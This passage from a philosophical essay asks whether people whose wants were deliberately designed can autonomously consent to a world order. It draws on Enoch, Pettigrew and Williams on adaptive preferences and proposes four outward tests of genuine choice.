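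The trouble with this argument is that nobody creates their own wants from nothing. Citizens of an ordinary Case B also got their attachment to the charter from others, mostly parents, schools and friends. If outside influence were enough to discredit a choice, no vote in history would count, and neither would the founders' own decisions, since their upbringing shaped them too. Anyone who discounts the designed votes has to explain what is wrong with shaping people's wants by design in particular.

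Designers could shape what people want more reliably than parents, whose children often disagree with them, but that alone doesn't seem to make a choice to stay count for less. Nearly all parents succeed in raising children who don't want to torture anyone, and we don't think a child's refusal to torture counts for less because upbringing so reliably produces it.

### Telling good shaping from bad

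In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) considers whether injustice produced a person's desire. One of his examples is a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants to do this, and she wants to be someone who wants it. Enoch thinks this agreement between her desires may only show how deep the oppression goes, though some philosophers treat such agreement as the sign that a desire is truly one's own. He also denies that the problem is what she wants, since another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that didn't expect it.

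Enoch concludes that the woman's choice is not fully her own because injustice towards her shaped her wants. When she acts on them, she is more like "a pawn in someone else's game" than the author of her life. Her choice is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the more it shaped the want. The injustice also has to be connected to the want in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years and the prisoner comes to love playing it, Enoch sees nothing suspect in that love.

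Enoch's account works well for Case C if the ruler terrorised his subjects until they came to adore him. It is harder to apply to people whom a founder designed from the start. Enoch normally requires an injustice towards the person who has the want, but before the design there was nobody to wrong. He thinks it would be circular to count the design of her wants as the injustice, because the injustice is supposed to explain why the wants are not her own. The founder must therefore have wronged her in some other way, such as by denying her a fair share of power. If every designed citizen has an equal vote, there may be no such wrong.

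Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, finds another circularity in Enoch's account. He imagines a system perfectly designed to create the wants it then satisfies. Whether the system is oppressive depends partly on whether those wants adapted in the bad way, and on Enoch's account that depends on whether the system is oppressive. Pettigrew's example is a society that leads women to be moderately selfless and men moderately selfish, then gives both the roles they have come to want. He worries that there would be no fact of the matter about whether this society oppressed anyone.

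A designed world order would be such a system on the largest possible scale. Enoch could reply that some wrongs, such as starving people, do not depend on what the victims want. That would resolve the case of a cruel charter, but not that of a mediocre one that violated nobody's rights while keeping humanity far short of what it could achieve.

Pettigrew also argues that a want can come from injustice and still be a person's own. He imagines a gay man who prizes self-reliance and joins an activist group only because he can't overcome his society's homophobia alone. The man comes to value working with the others and would now choose to do so even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say the man's choices lack autonomy.

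In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew asks how much room an influence leaves people to make up their own minds. Someone who became selfless because her family punished every selfish wish had very little room. Someone whose society taught in every novel and classroom that only productive lives have value may have had room to think, but no other ideas to consider. Pettigrew contrasts both people with Holt, who has a child only because of unjust pressure from a partner and society. By attending closely to the child, Holt comes to see parenting differently and to value it. Pettigrew would treat Holt's consent to a second child as fully effective.

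He thinks installing wants by involuntary hypnosis would leave no room at all. Designing people to have certain wants could be just as bad, but it need not be. A founder could give people an initial fondness for her charter and leave them fully able to reconsider it, as good parents do when they pass on their own beliefs. Or she could make her opinion permanent by giving them a fondness that no experience or argument could ever weaken.

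This distinction seems more useful than Enoch's for judging designed people, because it depends on what they can still do rather than on whether anybody wronged them. It also covers the party loyalist, who destroys his own ability to reconsider. Enoch thinks even someone who arranges to lose her autonomy is not fully autonomous afterwards, though he calls such cases complicated.

### Four tests

People choosing between world orders could not examine ten billion minds for desires that resist change, so they would have to rely on outward signs, all of which can mislead.

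The easiest test to apply is whether people meet real alternatives. Before voting, anyone in Case B could spend a few years in a province that was trying out other rules. The ruler in Case C would have little reason to allow this unless he was certain of his subjects' devotion. A society like Pettigrew's, where people have no other ideas to think with, would fail the test. But designed citizens might pass it, touring every province with interest and always coming home because their designers had chosen their tastes. The test would also wrongly discount the choice of a people who refused to allow slavery without ever having lived with it.

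We could also look at whether dissent can arise and spread. Suppose each dissenter persuades *r* others on average. If *r* is less than 1, a single dissenter leads to a limited number:

total dissenters = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

That is two people if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, dissent can keep growing until it reaches a majority. A police state keeps *r* low by arresting dissenters, and a designer could keep it low by making listeners immune to dissent.

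But *r* is also low when the dissenters are wrong. People who argued for slavery would win few converts in a society that had thought hard about it. A low *r* would be more suspicious if good arguments regularly changed people's minds about taxes, science and religion but never about the charter. Even then, a founder could design a tenth of the population to object and everyone else to enjoy the debate without being persuaded, so that a visitor would see a lively opposition that never grew.

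People might change their minds if they learned where their wants came from. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power itself produced that acceptance by coercion, in which he included indoctrination. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), Williams thought that someone who learned she accepted a moral claim only because of another person's power would have no reason to go on accepting it. This test would work against much propaganda, since people trust a story less once they know who spread it and why.

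Designed people could still pass this test, because a founder could make them grateful for their design and happy to read the full records of it. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey attributes to Williams a related test of whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Designed people would pass that test too, since they would accept their rulers even without police.

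The knowledge test can also reject choices that should count. A citizen might discover that she opposes slavery only because compulsory schools taught her to. She would still have excellent reasons to oppose it, and would probably find them if she looked. Aytac objects instead that a state can win people's acceptance through its power without dominating them. For example, people may accept the state's justification because its power over others has become part of their social identity.

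The remaining test, whether those who shaped people's wants gain by it, gives the wrong answer in some cases. The ruler in Case C does gain, since his subjects' devotion keeps him in office. But a founder might design everyone to share her religion, then give up all her power and die poor, believing she had saved them. She would have gained nothing, yet her followers would be no more able to reconsider than the ruler's subjects. Parents who raise affectionate and honest children gain a great deal and do nothing wrong.

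Cheating would be harder if some people grew up without the usual design. If one child in a thousand did, a world of ten billion would have ten million such people. If 85% of them voted to keep the charter, compared with 99% of everyone else, the charter would probably have won a majority without the design. If only 20% did, the design would have produced the majority.

The comparison is imperfect because somebody would have to raise the ten million, and no upbringing is neutral. Several groups with quite different upbringings would give better evidence than one. If they all came to favour the charter, it would be hard to explain their agreement by any one upbringing.

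### Is it better to know that one is held?

In Case A, people who want to leave at least know that machines are holding them. People in the designed order have no such grievance, and they live without fear or the regular revolts that occur where an order has to defeat its opponents. Under a good charter, design would therefore be much better for them than open coercion, even if it deprived them of something.

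If the charter is bad, whether the choice counts depends partly on what makes a life go well. Enoch notes that if a want is like an itch, its history doesn't matter, because an itch is a reason to scratch wherever it came from. On that view, the designed people's lives go very well, since they get everything they want. Enoch himself thinks that a good life includes shaping one's own life, and that satisfying wants caused by injustice doesn't achieve this.

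Escape is less likely in the designed order. If enforcement in Case A had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any century, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million years, and people who hated the charter would be ready to take advantage of it. Designed people would probably help repair the machines after such a failure. Their order could still change if their wants drifted or the designers had made a mistake.

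Outsiders or a dissenting minority would also find it harder to help designed people. They could free the people of Case A by switching off the machines, but designed people left to do as they liked would restore the charter. To free them, somebody would have to change their wants without their consent, and Enoch holds that wants improved by unjust means also lack autonomy. He adds that a lack of autonomy is not in itself a reason to interfere. Overriding a person's choice may violate her sovereignty, her claim to have the last word about her own life, even if the choice does not express wants that are truly her own. So the designed voters' decision may deserve some respect even though it is poor evidence that they chose well.

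Someone deciding whether to enter such an order is in a better position to judge it than its citizens are, because it has not yet shaped her wants. If she fears its charter is wrong, she has more reason to avoid an order that designs people to be content than one that openly coerces them, because coerced people would still want something better. If the order would redesign her on arrival, she can be sure she would be glad she came. But she would be equally glad in any order that did the same, so her future gladness is no reason to choose this one.
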